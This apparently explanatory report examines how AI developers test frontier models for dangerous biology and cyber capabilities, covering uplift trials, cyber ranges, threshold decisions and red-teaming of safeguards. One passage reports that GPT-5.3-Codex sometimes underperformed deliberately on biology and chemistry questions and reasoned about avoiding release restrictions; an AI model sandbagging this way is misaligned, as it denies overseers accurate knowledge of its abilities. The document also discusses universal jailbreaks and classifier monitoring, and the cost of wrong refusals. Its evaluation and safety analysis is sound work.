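Testing a finished model can come too late, because having a dangerous model is risky even before it is sold. Anthropic's 2023 policy aimed to detect during training when a model was nearing a dangerous threshold. It measured progress in effective compute, roughly the amount of computing that would have produced the same model if training methods had not improved. Staff would test the model after every fourfold increase in effective compute. They aimed to set the tests to trigger at about one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would reach the level of ability that worried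 them.

Suppose the dangerous level is 600 units of effective compute. With a sixfold buffer, the tests should trigger from 100 units. In the worst case, staff test the model at 99 units and it just passes as safe. The next test, after a fourfold increase, comes at 396 units and triggers while the model is still well short of 600. Training could even continue during the tests, as long as effective compute grew by no more than another half, because the buffer is 1.5 times the interval. If staff had tested only at every eightfold increase, the next test would have come at 792 units, past the dangerous level.

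The arithmetic assumes that the warning signs appear well before the dangerous ability, which may not happen if ability jumps. Suppose a model shows nothing unusual at 396 units, then acquires both the warning signs and the dangerous ability at around 500. The next scheduled test would not come until 1,584 units. If a model had already passed the threshold, Anthropic's rule was to lock down access to its weights immediately and call in senior staff, including the chief executive, to consider whether to delete the weights.

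A model's abilities can also improve without a long training run. Better tools or a new fine-tuning method might improve a model quickly, which is why the policy also required tests every three months. Those tests would eventually detect the change, but perhaps too late. Anthropic estimated effective compute from general measures, such as how well a model predicts text, but a developer that added a large collection of virology papers to the training data might improve the model's virology far more than its general score.

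Poor elicitation uses up the same margin. If evaluators elicit only the ability expected of a model with a third of the effective compute, the tests will trigger at 300 units instead of 100. A test at 297 units would not trigger, and the next would come at 1,188, about twice the dangerous level. In the worst case, the scheme can tolerate an error of only a factor of 1.5.

### Trials with people at a keyboard

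Only a trial that compares people who have the model with people who do not can measure uplift directly. In the simplest trials, participants work only at a computer.

Zhang and colleagues recruited 57 novices. Ten came from subjects such as English and philosophy, and the other 47 had a background in science or engineering and could program. The first ten alternated between working with models and working with only the internet, so each person's results could be compared across the two conditions. The programmers each worked under one condition, usually on a single task. The tasks came from eight sets of biology problems, and participants had up to 13 hours for the longest. Those working with models could use several of the leading models of mid-2025 at once.

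In the main result, novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate than those without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). This is a ratio of odds, so it overstates the change a little if read as a ratio of success rates. After adjustment, accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or about three and a half times. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them, above the 22.2% that experts had scored with the internet but no AI. Novices with models also beat the experts on two of the other three sets for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores.

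The models often did better alone than novices did with their help. On one set of molecular biology questions, the best model scored 49.2%, while novices with models scored 25.3%. This suggests that the novices made the results worse, perhaps by rejecting correct answers or asking poor questions. They were also overconfident. When novices with models reported complete confidence in an answer, they were right about 45% of the time, and in a laboratory a confident mistake can waste a week.

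Models showed no benefit in one task, a long virology problem on which novices without them scored 58.2% and novices with them scored 53.4%. Everybody in that task had received the key scientific paper beforehand, so a model had less to add. The organisers had also accidentally left out part of the instructions. Zhang and colleagues could not hide from participants whether they had a model, and some questions from two of the sets were available online. These flaws seem unlikely to have produced a fourfold difference.

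Testing whether a model helps people plan an attack measures the threat more directly than testing its answers to biology questions. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, published with the model in May 2025, describes a trial in which people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and the others also had a Claude model without its safeguards. Using a rough model of the risk, Anthropic had estimated that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable, while five times or more would mean significant additional risk. The internet group scored 25% on average, people with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and people with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%. The uplift from Opus 4 was about 2.5 times, just below the 2.8 threshold.

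That result offers little reassurance. Zhang and colleagues point out that earlier trials of this kind had only eight to ten participants, so two or three unusually good or bad plans could have moved the ratio across the threshold. The upper band also seems badly matched to the test. If the comparison group scores 25%, a perfect score is only four times as high, so no model could have reached an uplift of five times.

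Later planning trials have included more skilled people. In 2026, Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview with biologists of about PhD level. Those who had the model earned 64% of the available marks on average, against 37% for those with only the internet, though the assessors judged none of the plans fully viable. OpenAI ran a similar test of GPT-4 in 2024 with 50 experts and 50 students. The experts' accuracy improved by 0.88 points out of ten and the students' by 0.25, but neither change was statistically significant. The two trials cannot establish a trend because their tasks and marking schemes differed, although the difference in results is consistent with two years of progress.

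### The wet-lab trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of large language models (LLMs) in a wet lab, where people handle cells and liquids instead of files. Active Site, a non-profit, ran the trial in Massachusetts over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. It recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of laboratory experience in the relevant techniques. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. The other 76 could use only the internet.

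The participants had five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring genetic material. Together these stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff gave participants goals but no instructions, and participants had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked during 39 four-hour sessions. The judges did not know which group each sample came from.

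Success meant completing the three middle tasks. Four people with models (5.2%) and five without them (6.6%) did so, a difference that chance could easily produce. Models may have helped with growing cells, where 68.8% of people with them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of people without them. People with models also finished that task about six days sooner. They generally got further through the work too, with a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked.

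After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that access to language models multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect was positive. Because they chose this analysis after the fact, it deserves less weight than the one they had committed to in advance, though it uses much more of the data.

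Novices in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. By the last week, those with access to models thought they were less useful than they had in the second week, while those without access had come to think models were more useful. Joe Torres, who co-wrote the study, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

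### What a null result can rule out

The trial was too small for the question it ended up asking. For a comparison of two success rates, p₁ and p₂, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% in a two-sided test, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the stated size. To detect a doubling from 6% to 12%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.162 ÷ 0.0036, or 353 people in each group. Other common versions give two or three more, so the requirement is about 355. With 77 in each group, the chance of detecting that doubling is about one in four. Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test, which is somewhat more sensitive, and put their chance of detecting doubled odds at 36%.

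The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to finish, and about 75 people per group would have been enough to detect a difference that large. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. The work turned out to be much harder for beginners than any of them had expected.

The 95% interval for the main comparison runs from 0.24 to 2.62 times the success rate without models. (The combined estimate has the same upper end.) If the true rate without models is 6.6%, the data fit anything from models cutting success to under 2% to models raising it to about 17%. They do not fit the jump to 40% that the planners had in mind. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reasonably describes the result as giving some confidence that there was no large effect.

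A moderate effect could still matter a great deal. In the earlier calculation of expected deaths, a model that raised each group's chance of success by only 0.2 percentage points caused 2,000 expected deaths a year. A trial like this would need nearly 250,000 people in each arm to detect a rise from 6.6% to 6.8%. No developer will measure uplift that finely, so evaluators have to combine trials with other evidence about where attackers fail.

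Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* thought that if a repeat of the study found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. This estimate is a guess, but it allows for the obstacles outside the laboratory. Active Site's trial left out many of these, since participants did not have to acquire materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately instead of as one continuous project. The success rates in both groups are therefore probably higher than an untrained group would manage in reality.

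On the other hand, the trial may have missed some of the help that models can give. Two in five people with models never uploaded a picture, although one might have helped the model diagnose a failed experiment. A committed attacker might practise for much longer than the four hours of training that participants received. METR adds that the trial covers only one threat, a novice learning to do laboratory work. A trial of whether models help expert teams design something new would need scarcer volunteers, be harder to mark, and require closer supervision because the research itself could be dangerous.

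### Where the novices went wrong

The next generation of models might help beginners who fail in the lab because a model gave them bad advice, but it will not much help those who fail because they lack manual skill. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a study by SecureBio and RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) used the conversation records and laboratory notebooks from Active Site's trial to find out which of these problems caused the failures. They looked closely at the DNA assembly task, in which people first had to choose the right pieces from a supplied set and the right method for joining them. Both choices require reading and reasoning but no manual skill.

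Of the 77 people with models, 60 requested materials, and the original analysis recorded 56 of them as having chosen correctly. Only 12 of the 56, about one in five, succeeded, which made the hands-on work look like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces, only some of them right, and then used the wrong ones. According to the notebooks, 33 people used the right pieces in their last attempt, and 29 of those also used the right method. Twelve of those 29, or 41%, succeeded.

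So a large part of the failure happened before manual skill mattered. The 41% probably overstates somewhat how often the others would have succeeded at the bench, because people who chose correctly may have been more able or more careful in general. As a rough upper estimate, if good advice had led all 60 people to the right pieces and method, and 41% had then succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12.

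Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make these mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions, so the trial is weaker evidence about current models. According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic said in August 2026 that its model Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks. But better advice alone does not establish uplift, because people may ignore it or carry it out badly.

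By early November 2026, nobody appeared to have published a wet-lab trial with novices using 2026 models. According to METR, such evidence arrives late because developers usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, while Active Site's trial took a team of four more than a year. Four new frontier models came out during the trial. METR proposes running trials about twice a year, separately from any one release, and using the results to interpret quicker tests. This works only if a developer can tighten its safeguards after a bad result, so it suits hosted models better than ones whose weights are public.

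### Attacks on a simulated network

Cyber evaluators can come closer to the real task by building a copy of a company's network, known as a cyber range, and letting the model attack it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has used a simulated 32-step attack that begins with gathering information about the network and ends with taking control of all of it.

In April 2026, the institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May, the institute reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the attack in six of ten attempts. A single complete run is enough to show that the ability exists, even though the number of attempts was small.

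The range had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off an alarm. In a real company, staff and security software watch for intruders, cut off compromised accounts and fix the flaws that intruders used. If defenders had a 5% chance of catching the intruder at each step, the chance of getting through 32 steps unnoticed would be 0.95^32, or about 19%. A model that succeeded in three out of ten attempts on the undefended range would then succeed in about 6% of attempts on the defended one.

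Defenders can also make retrying less useful. On the undefended range, a model that succeeds 30% of the time has a 66% chance of at least one success in three attempts, and failures have no consequences. Against defenders, the first failure may reveal the method and let them block it. The undefended result is therefore better evidence of the risk to small organisations that nobody is monitoring than of the risk to a bank with a round-the-clock security team.

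On the other hand, the range also doesn't allow for a skilled criminal stepping in when the model gets stuck. Evaluators could hire a team to defend the simulated network and measure how often the team stopped the model. That would bring the test closer to the hardened targets in OpenAI's cyber thresholds, but the result would depend on the defenders' skill, and evaluators would need many more runs to separate the model's ability from the team's.

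## Deciding when the evidence does not settle the matter

A developer has to use its test results to decide whether a model has crossed each threshold. The evidence may show that the model has crossed a threshold or that it is still below it. If the evidence fits either conclusion, the developer can only say that it cannot rule out that the model has crossed the threshold.

A single test can usually help rule a dangerous capability out or help rule it in, but not both. In its system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic separates rule-out tests from rule-in tests. A model that fails a rule-out test lacks something an attacker would need, but passing one does not show that a model is dangerous. Rule-in tests require reliable success at tasks much closer to the real danger, usually in a trial with people, and are much harder to run. Most of Anthropic's tests were rule-out tests,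 but two long virology tasks had thresholds for both. A score below 50% counted towards ruling the capability out, a score above 80% counted towards ruling it in, and anything in between meant that more evaluation was needed.

While models still failed the easy tests, developers could treat the risk as low without testing further. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that its models now passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that a model's risk was low. But passing those tests did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic called this a "zone of ambiguity". It had supported a large wet-lab trial, hoping to resolve the ambiguity, but the results were also ambiguous and arrived after stronger models had come out.

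A developer can confirm that a model has dangerous abilities much faster in cybersecurity than in biology. A model that breaks into a copy of a well-protected system has directly shown the dangerous ability, but nobody could ethically run the decisive test for biology.

"Cannot rule out" is also a broad verdict. A developer might apply it to a model it thinks has a 5% chance of being over the threshold, or to one it thinks has a 90% chance.

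### The case for precaution

Developers have mostly responded to inconclusive test results by treating the model as if it had crossed the danger threshold and applying stronger safeguards. The argument for doing so is that tests cannot show that the model lacks the dangerous ability, that releasing a dangerous model without these safeguards would do far more harm than putting them on a harmless one, and that the developer can afford them.

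According to *Activating ASL-3 protections*, published with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic's rules required it to apply the higher standard unless it had determined that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold, so the company had to apply that standard when the evidence was unclear.

The argument has a simple mathematical form. A developer that counts everybody's costs should add the safeguards if

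p × e × L > C

where p is the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, L is the expected harm from releasing such a model without the safeguards, e is the share of that harm the safeguards would prevent, and C is what the safeguards cost, including the trouble they cause legitimate users. Suppose, with invented numbers, that L is $10 billion, e is one half and C is $50 million. The developer should then act if p is above 1%. It doesn't have to think that the model is probably dangerous.

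Tests can sometimes show that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Anthropic ruled it out for Claude Sonnet 3.7 in early 2025, and no wet-lab trial is needed to rule it out for a small model that cannot answer basic questions. Tests fail to rule out the ability only when a model is near the threshold or the evaluator has not tried hard enough. The second case is a problem because a developer that tests badly can truthfully say that it cannot rule anything out. This does no harm if the developer then adds safeguards, but nobody learns anything about the model.

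There is also some evidence that models can make themselves look weaker than they are. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports findings by Apollo Research, a firm that tests models for deception. Apollo found that the model sometimes underperformed on questions in subjects such as biology and chemistry, even when nobody had given it a reason to, and that in some cases it reasoned about avoiding restrictions on its release. When OpenAI judges whether a model has crossed a threshold, it counts refusals as successes. This keeps refusals from lowering the score, but it would not catch a deliberately wrong answer.

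Weighing the harm of wrong refusals against the harm of a pandemic favors caution, but less strongly than it first appears. A wrong refusal may waste only an hour of a biologist's time, but wrong refusals happen every day and a catastrophe may never happen. Suppose a filter handles a million biology questions a day, of which ten are dangerous, and blocks 95% of the dangerous ones and 0.5% of the rest. It will block about 5,000 harmless questions a day to stop nine or ten dangerous ones. If each wrong refusal costs $20, the total is about $36 million a year. That is a small price if the filter substantially lowers the chance of a pandemic, but a large one if the model could never have helped anyone cause one.

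Wrongly restricting a cyber model can itself make attacks more likely. A researcher who looks for a flaw in order to repair it does much the same work as an attacker. If the safeguards stop the researcher, the flaw stays open, and a criminal may find it with another tool. This risk is much smaller with a biology model.

Whether the safeguards are affordable depends on the safety level. Anthropic concluded after nine months that it had been able to implement ASL-3 on its own and at reasonable cost. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it expected its classifier guards to add moderate computing costs and called some blocking of legitimate content inevitable. It had significantly reduced such errors since the research stage, limited the guards to biological weapons at first, and offered vetted organisations exemptions from some of the blocking. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a page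 for software developers, describes sending suspicious requests to a weaker model. The company expects this and its other cyber measures to affect a very small portion of traffic.

A small share of all traffic can still be a large share of one profession's work. The companies also have an interest in describing the burden as light, so their statements are more informative when they admit a burden than when they play it down. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI said it expected the safeguards to create more friction than it ultimately wanted, and that they could interrupt defensive security work and even long tasks with no apparent connection to security. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) adds that such a task would stop for customers who use the model through their own software, whereas ChatGPT users might get a chance to review the action. OpenAI also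 reports that Astra itself refuses fewer harmless requests than its predecessor. That is compatible with friction from the safeguards, because the monitors around a model can stop work that the model itself would have done.

### When the next safeguards do not exist

The argument for precaution weakens sharply when nobody has built the stronger safeguards. The developer then has to choose between holding the model back and releasing it with protections meant for a lower level. If holding it back would cost $3 billion in lost benefits, and would prevent all of the $10 billion in expected harm, the rule calls for it only when p is above 30%. (The developer also bears most of the cost of waiting, while the harm would fall mostly on other people, so a company that counted only its own losses would set the bar much higher.)

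Anthropic acknowledged in February 2026 that it might be unable to meet its higher standards without help from other companies and governments. It cited RAND's highest standard for protecting model weights, which is meant to stop the most capable state attackers and which RAND describes as "currently not possible".

A developer that cannot rule out a dangerous capability can still release the model if the next set of safeguards is ready. Without those safeguards, it can release the model only if it confidently concludes that the model lacks the capability, which creates a bad incentive to reach that conclusion. The incentive is strongest at the highest capability levels, where the dangers are greatest and the tests are least mature.

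The problem arose with Opus 4, which Anthropic could release under ASL-3 only after concluding that the model did not need ASL-4. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* objects that the company had promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 before reaching ASL-3 and had not publicly done so. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and pointed to the October 2024 revision, which had changed what the levels meant. By May 2025 Anthropic had a capability threshold above CBRN-3 to compare the model with, but it had not said in detail what it would do if a model crossed it.

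### Biology in 2025

Anthropic had largely decided how to protect Opus 4 before it had the test results. After releasing Sonnet 3.7, it decided to put stronger protections on its next frontier model even if it had not yet found them necessary. Anthropic said it wanted to be ready before the protections became mandatory and expected to need practice.

The evidence was mixed. In the weapons-planning trial, the uplift from Opus 4 was just within the range Anthropic considered acceptable, and all the plans contained critical failures. Opus 4 scored 83% on one virology task, above the threshold for ruling a model in, and 72% on the other, between the thresholds for ruling a model out and ruling one in. Specialists from Deloitte, a consulting firm, thought the model substantially increased the risk at certain stages of acquiring a weapon but still made mistakes that would have stopped many attackers.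 Some outside testers told Anthropic that the model behaved differently from any they had tested before.

Anthropic activated ASL-3 protections for Opus 4 but said that it had not determined whether the model required them, and that it might remove them if the model proved to be below the threshold. It ruled out the higher threshold because Opus 4 did no better than Sonnet 3.7 on short computational biology tasks and seemed unlikely to help experts design new weapons. Anthropic described its work on that threat as preliminary.

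Anthropic released Sonnet 4 at the same time under the older ASL-2 protections. It scored 55% and about 64% on the virology tasks, so both results fell between the thresholds. Its uplift in the planning trial was 1.7-fold, and Deloitte's specialists found it similar to Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic judged that these results together were enough to rule out the need for stronger protections.

Two months later, OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and use software on a person's behalf. In its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI treated the system as High in biology and chemistry while acknowledging that it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Its previous models had already been close to the threshold, and OpenAI reasoned that several recent improvements could together carry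 a model across it, even though each looked minor. Comparing each model only with the one before it could miss this cumulative effect.

OpenAI could not be sure because the test results were mixed. The agent did no better than earlier models on a set of virology questions, and it scored below the median expert at correcting faulty laboratory procedures. But when SecureBio independently gave it ten very hard questions that depended on searching the scientific literature, it answered four correctly, while OpenAI's o3 averaged 1.5. Seven other specialists each spent three to five hours with a version that did not refuse requests, and they thought it would particularly help graduate students and researchers who already had laboratory experience. Beginners would still need practical skill, and the model's mistakes could set back even a semi-experienced person by months.

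This evidence does not fit the High threshold well, because High concerns novices and the specialists saw the most benefit for people with training. They did, however, worry about a resourceful novice who kept trying. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, a LessWrong post, describes OpenAI's safeguards as "load-bearing" for the first time, since the company was no longer relying only on the system's lack of dangerous ability. In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that also works on biological threats, praised OpenAI for classifying the system as High without waiting for definitive evidence.

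A precaution of this kind tends to become permanent. OpenAI repeated it for GPT-5 in August 2025, again without definitive evidence, and by February 2026 it was almost routinely treating new models in that series as High in biology. A company that has already paid for safeguards has less reason to fund a trial to find out whether they were necessary.

### Cyber in 2026

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a programming model from November 2025, was very capable in cybersecurity but below the High threshold, in OpenAI's judgment. In *Strengthening cyber resilience*, the company said it was planning as though each new model could reach High.

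GPT-5.3-Codex, released on 5 February 2026, was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cyber. The company had studied past attacks that caused severe harm and found that each required three skills: finding advanced flaws, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to repeat the attack or avoid notice. It had a test for each skill, with a "canary" score as a warning threshold. A High model should pass all three tests, but passing them does not prove that a model is High, because none of the tests included the active defences of a hardened target.

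GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three. It completed 12 of 15 attack scenarios on a simulated network at least once in 16 attempts, compared with eight for GPT-5.2-Codex. But it failed two of the scenarios that involved evading defences or attacking network infrastructure, and it solved none of a separate set of long attacks with realistic constraints from Irregular, an outside security firm. OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out High. For earlier models, its Safety Advisory Group and senior leaders had reviewed the results and found that the models were below the threshold. This time the group also reviewed the planned safeguards and found them sufficient for release.

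Astra is the only case in which a developer publicly moved from "cannot rule out" to "ruled in". On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it had concluded the previous night, from a few days of internal tests and expert assessments, that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It had not finished the safeguards for that level, so it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements and began monitoring every use in which the model acted through software.

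On 18 August, OpenAI estimated that monitoring took roughly 20% as much computing as the work being monitored, and many training and testing jobs were still on hold. Its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July was a separate reason for some of these measures, so the uncertain verdict on Astra was not responsible for all of the extra computing and delays. Still, OpenAI said "cannot rule out" when doing so disrupted its own work, which is evidence against the suspicion that developers say it only when they have safeguards ready.

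By 1 September the evidence was much stronger. Astra had a perfect score on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but the answers might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public only recently. Astra did far better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two unreported flaws in the process. In sessions led by experts, it took control of a computer through a hardened browser, and separately gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

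OpenAI decided that the model met the threshold, which requires such attacks on "many" hardened critical systems. The examples it published came mainly from browsers and one operating system, so the company had to interpret the wording, and it did so cautiously. It gave GPT-6 Cyber the same rating in November.

### Past one threshold but short of the next

In June 2026, Anthropic judged Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to be past CB-1 but not CB-2, and in September it judged the same of Claude Opus 5.5. These decisions are harder than the one about Opus 4. Anthropic had the ASL-3 safeguards ready for Opus 4 and used them anyway, so a mistake about CBRN-3 would have led to some unnecessary filtering. If Anthropic is wrong about CB-2, however, a model that can replace a leading weapons specialist would be behind safeguards built mainly for attackers with modest skills and resources.

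The evidence for the higher threshold is also weaker. A direct test would compare expert teams that have such a specialist with teams that have the model instead, and it would have the same difficulties as any trial with experts. Evaluators therefore have to rely on specialists' opinions and on tasks that stand in for parts of the work. Good results on those tasks do not show that the model can replace the specialist, and poor results may mean that the evaluators failed to elicit what the model can do.

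A precautionary approach would treat such a model as past CB-2 unless there is strong evidence that it is not. But the developer would then have to either apply safeguards that may not exist or withhold the model from most customers. The CB-2 verdict therefore has much greater consequences than the CB-1 verdict, yet it is based on less evidence.

The timing also invites suspicion, because Anthropic revised the wording of CB-2 on 26 May 2026, only weeks before it applied the threshold to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The new wording may well describe the danger better, but outsiders have little way of checking whether the models would have crossed the older version.

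### Judgement or fixed scores

Critics object that if a developer judges for itself whether a model has crossed a threshold, it can move the threshold without saying so. A company under pressure to release could find the evidence a little less worrying than it would have a year earlier, without lying or even noticing the change.

The 2025 decisions give the critics some support. Anthropic did not rule out Opus 4, even though the planning trial put it below the "acceptable" line, and did not rule it in, even though one virology score was above the line for doing so. It ruled out Sonnet 4 even though both of that model's virology scores meant that more evidence was needed. Each decision can be defended, and Anthropic had other evidence about Sonnet 4, but an outsider who knew only the scores and the lines could not have predicted all of the decisions. The research institute Epoch AI questioned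 in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* whether Anthropic's tests supported its decision about Opus 4.

Written thresholds and standards have also changed. On 14 May 2025, the month it released Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. In late 2025, OpenAI restated its High cyber threshold in terms of working attacks on well-defended systems through unknown flaws, or meaningful help with complex and stealthy intrusions. That sounds more demanding than its framework's wording about removing bottlenecks, which OpenAI used again when it judged GPT-5.3-Codex.

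A fixed score would stop this kind of drift. If a developer promised in advance to treat any model above 60% on a named test as dangerous, anyone could check whether it had kept the promise. The argument against fixed scores is that the available ones would have led to worse decisions. Under a rule based only on the planning trial, Anthropic would have released Opus 4 with the weaker protections. If OpenAI had set its biology threshold at the average human score on its virology questions, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, would already have crossed it.

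Even the human baseline can change. For what it described as the same set of 350 virology questions, OpenAI compared its models with an average human score of 40% in July 2025 and with a median expert score of 22.1% in February 2026. A model that scored 30% would have been below the first baseline and above the second.

Small differences in test scores can also decide how a model is classified. OpenAI had kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High because it was not consistent enough, and OpenAI associated consistency with a test of attacks on web applications. GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87% on that test and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%. With 34 challenges and three attempts at each, that is a difference of about three successes in 102, which chance could easily produce. A rule based on the web test alone would have relied on that difference, but OpenAI also considered the simulated network, where the difference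 was much clearer.

In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that in one domain it had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold safety buffer in its own policy, because its methods could not predict the buffer with confidence. It had also replaced some of the specified tests with ones it thought were better, and had run one round of evaluations three days late so that it could improve the elicitation. These choices technically broke the rules, but at least two of them seem to have produced better evidence than strict compliance would have.

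Both sides can use Anthropic's account from February 2026. Anthropic wrote that it had found its capability levels "far more ambiguous" than it expected and that the science of evaluation could not give decisive answers. This supports the reply, because if a developer with full access to the model cannot tell whether it has crossed a threshold, a single score probably cannot settle the question. It also supports the critics, because Anthropic had expected its thresholds to persuade other companies and governments to act, and found that its own uncertainty weakened the public case. Anthropic then rewrote the policy. *Section 2*, an online summary of part of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, describes the model as the first Anthropic assessed under the new approach, which puts less emphasis on ruling models in or out and more on overall risk. An overall judgement of risk is harder for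 outsiders to check than a verdict on a threshold.

The critics seem right about the incentive, and the developers seem right that current scores are not enough to settle the decision. But a developer can use judgement about the evidence and still decide in advance what it will do when it is unsure. Anthropic's 2025 rule did this by requiring stronger protections unless the company could show that the model was sufficiently far below the threshold. Scores can trigger safeguards under the same scheme. A model that passes an agreed set of tests gets the safeguards, and anyone who wants to remove them has to produce better evidence. OpenAI used canary scores in roughly this way for GPT-5.3-Codex. The developer would still decide what counts as "sufficiently far", which is why critics also want outside reviewers to see the evidence.

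## What it takes for safeguards to pass red-teaming

Once a developer decides to treat a model as dangerous, release depends on the model's safeguards, and the main evidence about them comes from red-teamers who try to defeat them. The safeguards pass only if the red-teamers fail, but almost any safeguard will hold against a weak team that tries only briefly. A useful pass condition therefore has to specify who the red-teamers must be, what they must fail to obtain and how long they must try.

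### The 2023 condition and its successors

In 2023, Anthropic made passing red-teaming a condition for releasing models that needed ASL-3 protections. World-class experts, working with prompt engineers (people skilled at wording requests to a model), had to attack the product thoroughly without getting information that would significantly enable catastrophic misuse. Anthropic would judge the information by its sophistication, accuracy, usefulness, detail and frequency. The safeguards might therefore have passed even if an attack produced one good answer in a thousand attempts, or reliably produced only textbook generalities.

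Anthropic expected red-teaming to take at least many dozens of hours for each subject, and wanted specialists in each threat rather than students or people with broad expertise. The subjects had to include cybersecurity and the most extreme chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Every form in which the company offered the model had to pass, including any that let customers modify it. Anthropic said it might add controlled experiments in which people about as skilled as real attackers would work, some with the model and some without it.

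This condition was demanding but fairly easy to check. Anyone who read the experts' logs could see how long they had worked and what they had obtained, although readers could still disagree about what "significantly" meant.

Under the policy in force in May 2025, Anthropic instead had to demonstrate through red-teaming that attackers with realistic access and resources were "highly unlikely to be able to consistently elicit" help that would greatly increase their ability to cause catastrophic harm, compared with other available tools. This relaxed the 2023 condition in several ways. World-class experts no longer had to fail, because Anthropic could argue that real attackers would lack their skill. The threshold for increased ability changed from "significantly" to "greatly". Attackers also had to succeed consistently for the safeguards to fail, though this change was smaller than it looks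 because the 2023 condition already took frequency into account. The new condition covered only generally accessible systems and left versions for vetted users to a separate rule.

Anthropic also dropped the minimum red-teaming effort. In a footnote, it left open the number of hours, the testers' level of access and the criteria for passing. It reasoned that a principled pass mark depends on other things, such as how well the company monitors use and how quickly it responds to jailbreaks. That is fair, since a jailbreak that works for a day is much less useful to an attacker than one that works for a year. But a company that sets no pass mark in advance can choose one after seeing the results.

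The 2025 condition was harder to meet in one respect, because it was a prediction about unknown attackers, while the 2023 condition concerned what a particular team managed to do. Anthropic therefore had to argue that if its testers failed, real attackers were likely to fail too.

In its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), Anthropic took the standard for these safeguards to mean putting significant obstacles in the most likely paths to harm. It rejected the view that safeguards must block every path or never fail. The company expected a non-expert to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so it concentrated on universal jailbreaks, which work for most dangerous questions in a subject. It acknowledged that its safeguards offered less protection against someone who needed only a little help.

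The July 2026 policy no longer has a separate red-team condition. Anthropic now recommends that developers make a "strong case" that their measures are difficult to "reliably, sustainably circumvent". It expects to meet that standard for CB-1 but does not guarantee it. Anthropic itself plans to keep its classifier guards at least as robust as its first ones, and to continue assessing the threat through red-teaming and payments to outsiders who report flaws. Its firm promise is again closer to doing red-teaming than to passing it.

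For CB-2, Anthropic recommends safeguards strong enough that even well-resourced attackers are unlikely to jailbreak a model reliably. Its own plan for that threshold is less specific, and the company promises only protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for a wider set of uses. For a later threshold, on automated research, it has one measurable goal for its internal testers, who should become better at finding potential jailbreaks than all the participants in its bounty programmes combined.

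### Designing a test that attackers could fail

In the AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, the UK institute recommends five steps for evaluating safeguards against misuse:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, which attackers they must stop and what the developer is assuming.
2. List the planned safeguards. Some stop users from getting harmful help, some keep attackers out of the system altogether, and some keep the other safeguards effective over time.
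3. Gather evidence that they work, from red-teaming and other tests, with outsiders either producing some of the evidence or checking it.
4. Plan regular reassessments, because people will develop new jailbreaks after release.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim, and show the reasoning to outsiders.

A developer that writes down its requirement before testing will find it harder to lower the requirement later. But the five steps don't set a pass mark, so a developer could follow all of them and still set its requirement too low.

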